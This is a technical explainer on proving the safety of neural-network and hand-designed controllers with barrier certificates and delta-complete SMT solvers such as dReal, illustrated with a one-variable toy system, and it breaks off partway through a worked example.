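# Verifying neural-network controllers with barrier functions and delta-complete SMT solvers

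## Controlled systems, invariant sets and trained controllers

A barrier function is a mathematical tool for proving that a controlled system, such as a self-steering car or a satellite turning towards a target, never reaches a state its designers consider unsafe. The proof requires certain inequalities to hold at every state in some region, and a type of program called an SMT solver can check them. The method suits controllers that engineers write by hand as short formulas. Engineers now also train neural networks as controllers, and it is much less clear how far the method works for these.

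### The closed loop

The state of a system is a list of numbers that includes everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. For a car following a painted line at constant speed, two numbers are enough: its distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The plant is the physical system being controlled, and the differential equation x' = f_p(x, u) describes it, where x is the state, x' is its rate of change and u is the input, such as the steering command. The controller is the rule u = h(x) that turns measurements of the state into an input.

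Substituting the controller's rule into the plant's equation eliminates the input and leaves x' = f(x). This equation describes the closed loop, which is the plant and controller taken together as one system. The closed loop follows a single path, called a trajectory, from each starting state, and safety is a claim about all of these trajectories.

A very small system is enough to show most of what follows. Take the plant x' = x + u, with one state variable. With no input, x doubles about every 0.7 time units, so the controller has to counteract that growth. Let the controller be u = −2 tanh(2x). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. This controller is already a neural network, if a tiny one: a single neuron multiplies x by 2 and applies tanh, and the output multiplies the result by −2. The closed loop is

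x' = x − 2 tanh(2x).

Near zero, tanh(2x) is roughly 2x, so x' is roughly −3x and the state shrinks quickly. At x = 1 the rate is about −0.93, and at x = 1.5 it is about −0.49, so the state still moves toward zero. But the input saturates at 2. Beyond x = 2, the plant grows faster than any input of that size can counter, so no controller with this limit can bring the state back. For this controller, the threshold is slightly lower, at about 1.9987. Trajectories that start closer to zero than this return to zero, and those that start further out diverge.

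### Why safety for all time needs an invariant set

Suppose any x above 3 is unsafe, and an engineer simulates the closed loop from x = 2. After two time units the state is at about 2.01 and seems to have stopped. After seven it has passed 3, and after ten it is near 31. A simulation that ended at two units would have missed the failure. A longer run would catch it, but there are infinitely many starting states, and no run, however long, shows what happens after it ends.

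Tests on real hardware have the same limit. *LeLaR* (2025) describes what it calls the first successful in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based satellite attitude controller, which its developers trained entirely in simulation. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), the learned controller met a pointing criterion of 1° per axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's standard hand-designed controller met it in three of seven. These results are good evidence that trained controllers are worth having, but weak evidence that they are safe. Even if the trials were independent, seven successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as about 35%.

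A more careful alternative is to compute, with guaranteed error bounds, every state the system could reach from any of its starting states after one time step, then after two, and so on. But each step has to round the set of possible states outwards a little, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. In *Vancomycert*, a study of a neural network that doses an antibiotic, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give this compounding of errors as the reason such tools cannot provide guarantees over unlimited time.

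An invariant set is a set of states that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. It avoids the problem because nobody has to follow the trajectories. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) sets out that a system is safe if such a set contains every starting state and no unsafe one. In the small example, the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 is invariant. At its right end x' is about −0.49 and at its left end about +0.49, so the motion points inwards at both ends, and a continuous trajectory has no other way out. Evaluating the formula for x' at these two points is therefore enough to show that a trajectory starting in the interval stays there forever. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) compares this to the way programmers reason about loops, by finding a property that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves.

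With two or more state variables, the boundary of the set is a curve or surface with infinitely many points, so evaluating them one by one is no longer possible. A barrier function is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside, so its sign describes the boundary and turns the question about it into an inequality that a solver can work on.

In the dosing study, Sirman and colleagues use an invariant to prove that the concentration of vancomycin in a patient's blood never exceeds the safe limit, however many doses follow. Too high a concentration can damage the kidneys. The network sets a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Suppose the concentration at dosing time is c, at or below the limit, and the previous dose has already peaked, so the amount already in the blood can only fall. If the new dose alone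 adds no more at its peak than the gap between c and the limit, the total stays at or below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again.

They also point out that programs for verifying neural networks usually examine the network in isolation. Such a program can prove that no single dose exceeds some amount, but it doesn't model how doses accumulate in the blood. The dosing problem can be split so that a proof assistant handles the pharmacology, leaving only a simple linear inequality between the network's input and output to verify. Many control problems don't split like this. Whether a steering command is safe, for example, depends on where the car is and what it does next, so the verifier has to analyze the network and the plant together.

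### Laws that engineers write and laws that they train

A common hand-designed controller is the proportional-integral (PI) controller, which adds a multiple of the current error to a multiple of the error accumulated so far. The two multipliers, called gains, are its only tunable parameters. In an engine benchmark in *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches* (2018), where the task is to keep the air-fuel ratio within 2% of 14.7, the gains are 0.04 and 0.14. The accumulated error is part of the system's state. A fuel-control model in *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) has four state variables, and two of them (an estimate of the manifold pressure and the PI controller's internal state) belong to the controller. Earlier work had used a barrier function to find an invariant set for that system in normal operation.

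One pair of gains rarely suits a machine under all conditions. A gain schedule looks the gains up by operating point instead. In the aircraft example that Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Gain Scheduling*, use in their lectures, a gain in the pitch controller depends on airspeed and height. The schedule can also be a formula. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, gives an example in which ρ stands for the operating point:

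K_p = (0.35τ − 1)/c and K_i = 0.0625τ/c, with τ = √(133.6 − 16.8ρ) and c = √(4.8ρ − 8.6).

It is easy to calculate how this controller's behaviour changes. When ρ goes from 3 to 4, for example, the proportional gain drops from about 0.91 to 0.57. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, describe the approach as divide and conquer, since it breaks one nonlinear design problem into several linear ones for which good methods exist. They add that part of its appeal is that safety certification requirements are often based on linear methods.

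A readable controller can still be unsafe. Bernhardsson and Åström describe an example from Shamma and Athans, in which a controller for a resonant system has good stability margins at every fixed value of the scheduling parameter between −1 and 1, but the system becomes unstable when the parameter varies as cos(2t). Theorems guarantee stability if the parameter varies slowly enough, but Leith and Leithead remark that although designers widely invoke these results, they rarely work out what rate is slow enough for their own application. A gain schedule therefore needs a proof about the closed loop just as a neural network does, though the hope is that the formulas in its proof stay short.

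A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. Layer k computes V_k = σ(W_k V_{k−1} + B_k), where the matrix W_k holds the weights, B_k holds the biases, and σ is the activation function. The two activation functions relevant here are tanh and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(v, 0) for an input v. The network keeps no memory from one moment to the next, so unlike a PI controller, it adds no state variables.

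Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, trained networks like this to steer the line-following car described above. Each network has two inputs, one hidden layer of N tanh neurons and one output. It therefore has 3N weights and N + 1 biases, for a total of 4N + 1 parameters, which is 41 for ten neurons and 4,001 for a thousand. An evolutionary search adjusted the parameters to reduce an objective function that combined the distance and angle errors, the steering effort and the distance by which the car missed the end of the path. The function has no term for a safe region, so if the trained controller keeps the car inside one, that is a by-product of following the path well and still has to be proved.

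The proof has to handle the controller's whole formula. A PI law adds two terms to the closed loop, and if the plant is also linear, a standard calculation shows whether the system is stable. The thousand-neuron steering network adds a tanh of a sum of a thousand tanh terms, each containing both state variables. A second hidden layer would nest this one level deeper. No individual weight has a meaning that an engineer could use to simplify the expression. ReLU networks are easier in one respect, because they are piecewise linear and solvers for linear arithmetic can reason about each piece exactly. The difficulty is the number of pieces, which can reach 2^N for N neurons because each neuron is either on or off.

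### What an SMT solver does

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula with unknowns and decides whether any values of the unknowns make the formula true. To prove that something always holds, an engineer therefore uses the solver to search for a counterexample. In the small example, the engineer could check whether any x between 1 and 1.5 satisfies x − 2 tanh(2x) ≥ 0. None does, and the answer "unsat" (for unsatisfiable) is a proof that the state moves back towards zero at every one of the infinitely many points in that interval. Extending the interval to 2.5 makes the formula satisfiable, and the solver can then return a counterexample such as x = 2.1, where the rate is about +0.1. Such counterexamples are useful because they show where the claim fails.

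Solvers can always give an exact answer for linear arithmetic. Once formulas over the real numbers may include functions like sine, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. Closed loops often contain such functions, including the trigonometric functions that describe a turning car and the exponentials inside tanh. The solver used in most of the work described here, dReal, avoids this problem by allowing a small numerical tolerance, delta, in its answers.

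### Four meanings of scale

The difficulty of verifying a neural-network controller with an SMT solver depends on the network's depth and width, the number of state variables, and the form of the barrier function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) says that SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks because of their exponential complexity. Eight years earlier, Tuncali and colleagues used dReal to verify steering networks with up to 1,000 neurons. Both can be right, because the steering networks had only one hidden layer, the car had two state variables, and the barrier function was a quadratic whose boundary is an ellipse.

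The width and depth of the controller determine how long the closed-loop formula is and how deeply its terms nest. The barrier function has its own complexity. The polynomial x² − 2.25, which is zero at ±1.5 and negative in between, is enough for the small example, but a barrier can also be a neural network. The neuron count reported in a paper may therefore be the barrier's, in which case the result is little evidence of how large a controller the method can handle. The number of state variables sets the dimension of the region the solver has to search, which is one for the small example, two for the car and four for the fuel system.

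The required precision is easy to overlook because it can't be determined from the size of a network. The intervals from −1.5 to 1.5 and from −1.99 to 1.99 are both invariant, but the inward rate at the ends is 0.49 for the smaller interval and only about 0.009 for the larger. A solver that tolerates errors of 0.01 can therefore confirm the smaller set but not the larger one, although the plant, the controller and the type of barrier are the same.

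The engineer starts by writing safety as a condition on a barrier function, giving that condition to the solver and finding a candidate function that might satisfy it. If the solver is too slow, the engineer has to find out which of the four sizes is responsible and then switch methods or divide the proof. Once the proof is complete, the engineer still has to work out what it guarantees about the controller that actually runs.

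## Writing safety as a condition a numerical solver can check

A barrier function proves safety by satisfying three inequalities that involve the closed loop x' = f(x), the set X₀ of possible initial states, and the set U of unsafe states.

### The three conditions

Tuncali and colleagues define a strict barrier certificate as a differentiable function B with these properties:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
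2. B(x) > 0 for every x in U.
3. ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0.

∇B(x) · f(x) is the Lie derivative of B. The gradient ∇B(x) gives the slope of B along each state variable, and f(x) gives each variable's velocity, so their dot product is the rate at which B changes as the system moves through x. Under the third condition, B is decreasing wherever a trajectory touches the boundary, so the trajectory is moving back inside.

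The idea goes back to Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a gearbox changing gear, but the method is easiest to follow for continuous motion alone.

Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, proves that conditions of this kind imply safety. Suppose a trajectory starts with B ≤ 0 and has B > 0 at some later time t₁. B is continuous along the trajectory, so there is a last moment t₀ before t₁ at which B ≤ 0, and B is zero at that moment. By the third condition B is falling at t₀, so it is negative immediately afterwards, which contradicts the choice of t₀ as the last such moment. B therefore never becomes positive on a trajectory that starts in X₀, and by the second condition such a trajectory never reaches U. The argument places no limit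 on t₁, so the result holds for all time.

For the small example from the previous section, x' = x − 2 tanh(2x), take B = x² − c, whose boundary is at x = ±√c. Its Lie derivative is 2x times x', or

2x² − 4x tanh(2x).

The formula is symmetric, so one value settles both ends of the interval.

| Boundary at | c | Lie derivative at the boundary | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.25 | −1.02 | holds |
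| ±1.5 | 2.25 | −1.47 | holds |
| ±1.998 | 3.992 | −0.0026 | holds |
| ±2 | 4 | +0.0054 | fails |

The last two boundaries differ by a tenth of a percent, and the first of them passes only narrowly.

### Why the third inequality has to be strict

Replacing "< 0" by "≤ 0" in the third condition would allow an unsafe system to satisfy all three conditions. For example, let x' = 1, so that the state moves to the right at constant speed, and let B = x³. Let the system start at x = −1, and let every x ≥ 1 be unsafe. The Lie derivative of B is 3x², which is zero at the only boundary point, x = 0, so the weakened third condition holds, as do the other two. Yet the state crosses zero after one time unit and is unsafe after two. This happens because the third condition applies only at x = 0, where B is flat, and B rises on both sides of that point.

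According to Liu, the 2004 paper used the weaker inequality, which is unsound. Later papers usually correct the inequality without noting the change. *BarrierBench* (2025), a set of problems for testing how well language models construct barrier certificates, credits the theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie but states it with the strict inequality.

A non-strict inequality is sound if it holds throughout a region, not just at the boundary. If the Lie derivative is zero or negative at every state the system can occupy, B never rises. Liu notes that the 2004 paper also had this version, and that it was attractive for computation because the functions that satisfy it form a convex set. The average of two valid barriers is therefore also valid, and standard optimization methods can search for one. This fails for the boundary-only condition, because averaging two functions moves their zeros. However,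 the region-wide condition rules out good barriers. On the region from −3 to 3, x² − 2.25 easily satisfies the strict boundary condition, but its Lie derivative at x = 3 is about +6.

An intermediate version, which researchers also use for control barrier functions, lets B rise inside the set at a rate that must shrink to zero as B approaches zero, and requires B to fall just outside. In the sign convention used here, the Lie derivative must be at most α(−B) throughout an open region containing the set, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This rules out B = x³ for x' = 1, because B rises to the right of zero, where it would have to fall.

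### Why an exact boundary is fragile

A numerical solver can't locate the surface B = 0 exactly, because it works with small boxes of states and rounded arithmetic. If its tolerance is δ, it may treat any state with B between −δ and δ as a boundary state, and any Lie derivative above −δ as a violation.

This does no harm for the boundary at ±1.5, where the proof would succeed even with a tolerance of 0.8. At ±1.998 the tolerance has to be below about 0.0013, half the margin of 0.0026 in the table, because it has two effects. It relaxes the condition for a violation, and it widens the boundary to include states slightly further out, where the Lie derivative is closer to zero. With a tolerance of 0.002, the solver could report a possible violation even though the interval is invariant.

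At the threshold itself, about ±1.9987, no positive tolerance is small enough. The interval is invariant because its two end points are equilibria, where x' = 0. But the strict condition fails because the Lie derivative at the boundary is exactly zero.

Tuncali and colleagues avoid having to check the exact boundary by checking a much larger region. In their main query, they search the entire region of interest, except the starting states, for any point where the Lie derivative is −0.000001 or higher. If no such point exists, the third condition holds on any boundary the engineer later chooses inside the searched region. They then run two smaller queries, one for a starting state outside the chosen set and one for an unsafe state inside it. The method needs a function that falls almost everywhere, which is reasonable for a car that a good controller steers back to its line. The method would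 fail for x² − 2.25 on any region that extends past ±1.9987.

### Epsilon-barriers

Epsilon-barrier functions, which date from 2019, make room for numerical error in the definition itself. There are two types.

A Type 1 ε-barrier has a buffer between the level at which the solver checks the motion and the level B = 0 that marks the limit of safety. For a chosen ε > 0, it has to satisfy two conditions:

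- B(x) ≤ −ε for every starting state.
- For some γ > 0, the Lie derivative is at most −γ at every state with B(x) = −ε.

The function B + ε is an ordinary strict barrier, so trajectories never leave the set where B ≤ −ε and therefore never reach B = 0.

The function x² − 4 shows why the buffer is useful. It fails as an ordinary barrier because the Lie derivative at ±2 is positive. It works as a Type 1 barrier with ε = 1.75 because the Lie derivative is −1.47 at ±1.5, where B = −1.75. This proves that a state starting within 1.5 of zero never reaches ±2. Any ε above about 0.0054 would work in principle, but a smaller ε makes γ smaller, so the solver needs more precision. An engineer who is willing to give up part of the safe region therefore gets an easier query.

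Two theorems connect the definition to delta-complete solvers. The first, soundness, states that if the solver confirms the conditions, they hold exactly, not just up to δ. The second, relative completeness, states that for every ε-barrier, the solver must confirm it at some tolerance and at every smaller one. Relative completeness requires the set of starting states to have a simple enough shape, such as a box defined by strict inequalities. It doesn't show how to find an ε-barrier or bound how long the solver takes at the required tolerance.

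The standard test case, the time-reversed Van der Pol system, resembles the small example but has two dimensions. Trajectories inside a certain closed loop spiral in to the origin, and those outside it move away. The candidate barrier is a degree-six polynomial obtained from simulations, minus a constant that sets the level. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁴, dReal confirmed the barrier at level 90. The curve at level 110 lies beyond the loop, so no solver could confirm it. dReal also confirmed Type 1 barriers for a pendulum, at every level between 0.1 and 10 with ε = 0.01, and for a simplified jet engine, at every level between 1 and 10 with ε = 0.1. The pendulum's equation contains a sine, which the older algebraic methods for checking barriers can't handle because they only work with polynomials.

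Type 2 covers candidates whose trajectories cross the boundary but soon return. It uses a time T in addition to ε. Starting states must again satisfy B ≤ −ε. Every trajectory that starts in that set must, after time T, be in a strictly smaller set B ≤ −ε', with ε' > ε. Until then it may leave the original set, but it must stay within B ≤ −ε* for some ε* between 0 and ε. Safety follows by repeating the argument, because after each period of length T the state is back in the set B ≤ −ε.

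In one example, the system starts in a small square around the origin and has to avoid a larger square centred at (−1.55, −1.55). No level set of the simple candidate function is invariant. Some trajectories are outside the zero level after 0.14 time units and after 0.28. But dReal showed that all of them are within the level B = −0.1 by 0.4, and that none reaches the unsafe square before then.

This flexibility makes a Type 2 barrier harder to check, because the solver has to compute where trajectories go over the period T. Invariant sets were supposed to avoid this kind of reachability calculation, though here the errors can't accumulate beyond T. With a neural controller in the loop, the solver would also have to bound the network's output throughout the period, so Type 1 is the more natural choice there.

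### The engine example

The engine fuel controller is the most demanding system on which dReal confirmed a Type 1 barrier in these experiments. It is a useful baseline for neural controllers because engineers designed every part of it by hand.

Its four state variables are the actual pressure in the intake manifold, the air-fuel ratio relative to its ideal value, and the controller's pressure estimate and PI state. According to Deshmukh in *PWA Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, a feedforward part of the controller estimates the pressure from the observed airflow into the manifold, then uses the estimate to calculate how much air goes on into the cylinder.

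The barrier has the form B = zᵀPz − 0.01, where z is a list of 14 monomials (the four state variables and their ten products of degree two) and P is a constant 14 × 14 matrix. Because B is quadratic in the monomials, it has degree four in the state variables, and zᵀPz expands to up to 65 different terms. dReal confirmed that the Lie derivative is negative, with a margin, wherever B = −ε.

Deshmukh describes the throttle angle and engine speed as external inputs. A closed loop of the form x' = f(x) has none, so both are constants in the four-variable model. The proof therefore applies to steady operation and doesn't cover a driver who keeps moving the pedal.

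This result is hard to compare with the steering networks of Tuncali and colleagues because the controller, the state space and the barrier all differ in size between the two studies. The largest steering network has 4,001 parameters to the PI law's two gains, but the car problem is easier in the other two respects. The car has two state variables to the engine's four, and its barrier is a quadratic with at most six coefficients. Together, the studies show that dReal can handle a complicated barrier around a simple controller, and a simple barrier around a wide but shallow network. Neither shows whether it can handle a complicated barrier around a large network.

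### When a barrier must exist

If a search for a barrier fails, the engineer wants to know whether to search harder or to suspect that the system is unsafe. In a converse theorem, safety is the assumption and the existence of a barrier is the conclusion. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, proves an early converse theorem using the convexity of the region-wide condition.

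No such theorem can hold for every safe system, as the small example shows. Suppose the system can start anywhere between the two equilibria at about ±1.9987, inclusive, and every state at a distance of 2 or more from zero is unsafe. The system is safe, but no strict barrier of any shape exists, even though there is a gap between the starting states and the unsafe ones. B would have to be zero or negative at 1.9987 and positive at 2, so it would rise through zero for the last time somewhere in between. From 1.9987 onwards the state is either stationary or moving outwards, so the Lie derivative at that point can't be negative.

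This system is safe only if nothing disturbs it, since the slightest push at the equilibrium sends the state away. Converse theorems exclude such cases by assuming robust safety, which means that the system remains safe when a disturbance d(t) of size at most δ acts on it, so that x' = f(x) + d(t). Here δ bounds the physical disturbance and is not the solver's tolerance. In the small example, starting states within 1.5 of zero remain safe under any disturbance smaller than 0.49. For starting states within 1.998, this argument shows safety only for disturbances up to about 0.00065.

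Liu quotes Ratschan's theorem that a strict barrier exists if the system is robustly safe, the starting and unsafe sets don't touch, and the states outside the unsafe set form a bounded region. Liu also proves that if a system withstands disturbances of size δ, then for any smaller δ' it has a robust barrier, meaning one whose third condition still holds under disturbances of size δ'. This theorem requires that the set of states reachable under disturbances of size δ, including its boundary, not touch the unsafe set or its boundary. The reachable set must also be bounded, or there must be a limit on how fast f changes.

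The proof relies on Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero on a target set, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory outside the target. Liu takes the reachable set as the target and shows that under the smaller disturbance it attracts every trajectory that starts close enough to it. By a classical theorem, a Lyapunov function then exists, and B = V − c is a barrier for a small enough constant c. On each level of V near the target, the rate of decrease has a fixed positive lower bound, which is the margin γ in the definition of a Type 1 barrier. So robust safety guarantees a barrier with the slack that a numerical solver needs, at least when the reachable set is bounded.

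The guarantee is of limited practical help because V comes from the set of all reachable states, which the engineer usually can't compute, and V may not have a short formula. If a search among quadratics fails, a barrier of another form may still exist.

### From existence to proofs

Researchers have also studied whether a robustly safe system always has a formal safety proof, and whether an algorithm can find it. The proofs are written in differential dynamic logic, a system of rules for reasoning about differential equations step by step. Platzer and Qian (2025) proved a completeness result for purely continuous systems, meaning that every true statement of a certain kind has a proof, and Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) extended it to general hybrid systems.

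*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) addresses a problem that particularly affects invariant sets. The simplest notion of robustness requires a positive distance between the starting states and the unsafe ones. A proof by invariant set does not meet this requirement, because its central step must show that the system stays in the set when it starts from any state in the set, including those on the edge. In the paper's example, a cart must stay between −2 and 2, and a controller resets its velocity at least every half time unit. At −2 the controller sends the cart to the right at speed 1. This is safe because the cart is moving inwards, but there is no gap between its starting position and the unsafe region.

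Their definition lets the system start on the edge of the safe region as long as it is strictly inside at every later moment. It also covers cases that the definition based on robustness to disturbances excludes. For example, an object that starts at rest on the edge and accelerates inwards is robustly safe under their definition but not under the disturbance definition, because a constant outward push, however weak, carries it briefly across the edge.

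Platzer and Qian prove that every system that is robustly safe in this sense has a formal proof of safety, and that an algorithm can find it. They also give a version that, for a given size of disturbance, either produces a proof of robust safety or correctly reports that the system is unsafe under a disturbance of that size. These two outcomes resemble those of a delta-complete solver. Each proof covers a bounded period of time, but if a controller acts in repeated cycles, the same proof applies to every cycle, so the guarantee extends indefinitely.

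The results apply to polynomial differential equations, with starting and safe sets that polynomial inequalities can describe, so they don't cover tanh networks directly. An engineer could try to treat each neuron's output as an extra state variable, because the derivative of tanh is a polynomial in tanh. For the largest steering network, this would add more than a thousand state variables to the original two. Their starting values would also have to lie on tanh curves, which no finite set of polynomial inequalities describes exactly. ReLU networks are closer to what the theory covers. If the plant is polynomial, each linear piece of the network gives a polynomial closed loop, and the full system is a hybrid one that switches between these pieces, but a network with N neurons may have as many as 2^N pieces.

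## How a delta-complete solver certifies or refutes the condition

To check the third barrier condition, the engineer gives the solver its negation. For the small example x' = x − 2 tanh(2x) and the barrier B = x² − 2.25, the query is to find an x between −3 and 3 with

x² − 2.25 = 0 and 2x² − 4x tanh(2x) ≥ 0.

The answer "unsat" then proves that the Lie derivative is negative at every boundary state.

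The query has to negate "< 0" as "≥ 0", because "> 0" would bring back the unsound version of the condition. For the unsafe system x' = 1 with B = x³, the query with "> 0" has no solution, so the solver would return "unsat" and the engineer would conclude that the system is safe.

### Two answers, one of them exact

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, set out what a solver that uses rounded arithmetic can promise. The engineer supplies a query and a tolerance δ > 0. The delta-weakening of the query relaxes every part of it by δ, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ and f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ. A solver is delta-complete if it always stops and correctly returns one of two answers:

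- "unsat": the query has no solution.
- "delta-sat": the delta-weakening of the query has a solution.

If a correctly built solver returns "unsat", the original query has no solution, however large δ is, and the condition is proved. If it returns "delta-sat", some state either violates the condition or comes within δ of violating it. When the original query has no solution but its weakening does, both answers are correct and the solver may return either, so the method can raise false alarms.

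These are the answers that the definition allows for three boundaries in the small example:

| Boundary | Lie derivative there | Real violation? | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.5 | −1.47 | no | unsat | unsat |
| ±1.998 | −0.0026 | no | unsat | either |
| ±2 | +0.0054 | yes | delta-sat | delta-sat |

With the boundary at ±1.998, the solver is guaranteed to return "unsat" only if the tolerance is below about 0.0013. dReal's default tolerance of 0.001 is just small enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the point x = 1.998 satisfies the weakened formula because −0.0026 is greater than −0.01, so the solver may return "delta-sat" even though the barrier is valid. With the boundary at ±2, the condition is actually violated, so "unsat" would be wrong at any tolerance.

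### Why a tolerance makes the problem decidable

In *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), Gao, Avigad and Clarke recall why no algorithm can decide every exact query that contains addition, multiplication and sine. Since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer, a formula with sine can restrict its unknowns to integers. It can then express any polynomial equation over the integers, and no algorithm can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution.

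This argument needs unknowns that can be arbitrarily large. The queries in barrier proofs always have bounds, and an interval such as −3 to 3 contains only seven whole numbers. Gao and colleagues left the bounded case open but thought it was plausibly undecidable too. However, *Decidability bounds for Presburger arithmetic extended by sine* (2022) reports a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie that real arithmetic with sine restricted to the interval from −π to π is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) gives a version that also includes the exponential function, and tanh is a ratio of exponentials. So exact answers may well be possible in principle for the closed loops considered here. The case for a tolerance is mainly practical, because exact methods already require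 a great deal of computation for polynomials alone.

Gao and colleagues also construct a case in which bounds alone don't help. For any computer program, they define a number a whose kth binary digit after the point is 1 if the program has stopped within k steps, and 0 otherwise. Running the program gives as many digits of a as needed. But a is zero exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. With a tolerance of 0.001, running the program for ten steps is enough to answer the query "a = 0". If the program has stopped by then, a is positive and the answer is "unsat". If it hasn't, a is at most 2⁻¹⁰, which is below 0.001, so the answer is "delta-sat".

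The proof that an algorithm can answer every bounded query in this way uses continuity and a grid. Suppose the query is f(x) = 0. An inequality g ≥ 0 can also be written in this form, as g − v = 0 with an extra unknown v ≥ 0.

1. Compute a distance ε such that f changes by less than δ/4 between any two points closer together than ε. Such a distance exists because f is continuous and the region is bounded.
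2. Lay a grid over the region so that every point is within ε of a grid point.
3. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. If some computed value is less than δ/2 in size, the true value is less than 5δ/8. That grid point satisfies the weakening, so return "delta-sat".
5. Otherwise, the true value at every grid point is at least 3δ/8 in size, so f is at least δ/8 away from zero everywhere. Return "unsat".

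If the query has several constraints, a grid point counts as a solution only if it passes the test in step 4 for all of them.

The function x − 2 tanh(2x) never changes more than three times as fast as x, so a tolerance of 0.001 needs a grid spacing of about 0.00008, or about 72,000 points between −3 and 3. That is manageable for one state variable, but four would need more than 10¹⁹ points at the same spacing. Practical solvers therefore use a method that does most of its computation where the query is close to having a solution.

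A query is δ-robust if it either has a solution or has none even after weakening by δ. For these queries, both of the solver's possible answers are exact. Gao and colleagues show that determining whether a query is robust is as hard as the exact problem. Suppose an algorithm could test for robustness. A query that failed the test would have no solution, because any query with a solution is robust by definition. For a query that passed, a delta-complete solver would give the exact answer. Together, the two steps would decide every query exactly. This is impossible where the exact problem is undecidable, so in those cases an engineer can only choose a tolerance and run the solver.

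### Branch and prune

dReal searches with interval constraint propagation, which works on boxes of states, with one interval for each unknown. It depends on interval arithmetic, which computes a range that is certain to contain every value of a formula on a box.

Suppose the query is to find an x in [0.5, 1.6] with x − 2 tanh(2x) ≥ 0. On this interval, 2 tanh(2x) rises from about 1.523 to 1.993. Interval arithmetic subtracts the smallest of these values from the largest x and gets an upper bound of 1.6 − 1.523 = 0.077, but the true maximum is about −0.39. The bound is too high because x appears twice in the formula, and interval arithmetic lets the two occurrences take different values.

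The bound is positive, so the solver can't discard the box and splits it in half at 1.05. On the left half, the upper bound is 1.05 − 1.523 = −0.47. On the right half, 2 tanh(2x) is at least 1.941, so the upper bound is 1.6 − 1.941 = −0.34. The solver discards both halves and, with no boxes left, returns "unsat".

The solver can often shrink a box without splitting it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the constraint is x − y² = 0, with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were above 2, y² would be above 4 and could not equal x, so the solver cuts the interval for y to [0, 2].

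Several constraints can also work together. For example, suppose y = x and y = x², with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2]. The first equation narrows y to [1.5, 2]. The second requires y to be at least 1.5² = 2.25, which is outside that interval, so the solver proves without splitting that there is no solution.

The complete procedure keeps a list of boxes, which at the start contains only the whole region:

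1. Take a box from the list. If the list is empty, return "unsat".
2. Prune the box with each constraint in turn, and repeat until no constraint shrinks it further.
3. If nothing is left of the box, go back to step 1.
4. If the box is still too large to decide, split one of its intervals, put both parts on the list and go back to step 1.
5. Otherwise, return "delta-sat" together with the box.

In the original version, "too large" means wider than a limit set in advance based on δ. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, describe a version that instead tests the range computed for the constraint over the box. Once that range is no wider than δ and still includes zero, every point in the box satisfies the constraint to within δ.

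Gao and colleagues prove that this procedure is delta-complete if and only if the pruning step meets three requirements. They show each requirement is necessary by describing what can happen without it.

- **Pruning never enlarges a box.** Without this, the pruning step could keep returning the original box and the search would never end.
- **If part of the box remains, the computed range of the constraint over it includes zero.** Without this, the solver could cut the box [−1, 1] down to the single point 1 for the constraint x² + 1 = 0 and return "delta-sat", although x² + 1 equals 2 there.
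- **Pruning never removes a solution.** Without this, the solver could empty every box and return "unsat" for every query.

The third requirement matters most for safety proofs because a bug that breaks it can lead to an unsafe controller being certified, while a bug that breaks either of the first two wastes the engineer's time.

### Combining the conditions in one query

The procedure above handles constraints that must all hold at once. A complete barrier check also contains alternatives, because violating any one of the three conditions is enough to reject the candidate. Solvers such as dReal therefore combine interval constraint propagation with a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver. The SAT solver treats each constraint as a true-or-false variable and proposes a set of constraints that would together make the query true. Interval constraint propagation then searches for a state that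 satisfies the whole set. If it finds a state that does so to within δ, the solver returns "delta-sat". If it rules out every set that the SAT solver can propose, the solver returns "unsat".

In the small example, let the system start within 1 of zero, and let every state at a distance of 2 or more be unsafe. With B = x² − 2.25 on the region from −3 to 3, there are three ways to violate the conditions:

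- A starting state has B > 0. For x in [−1, 1], B is between −2.25 and −1.25, so the solver discards the box.
- An unsafe state has B ≤ 0. For x in [2, 3] or [−3, −2], B is between 1.75 and 6.75, so the solver discards both boxes.
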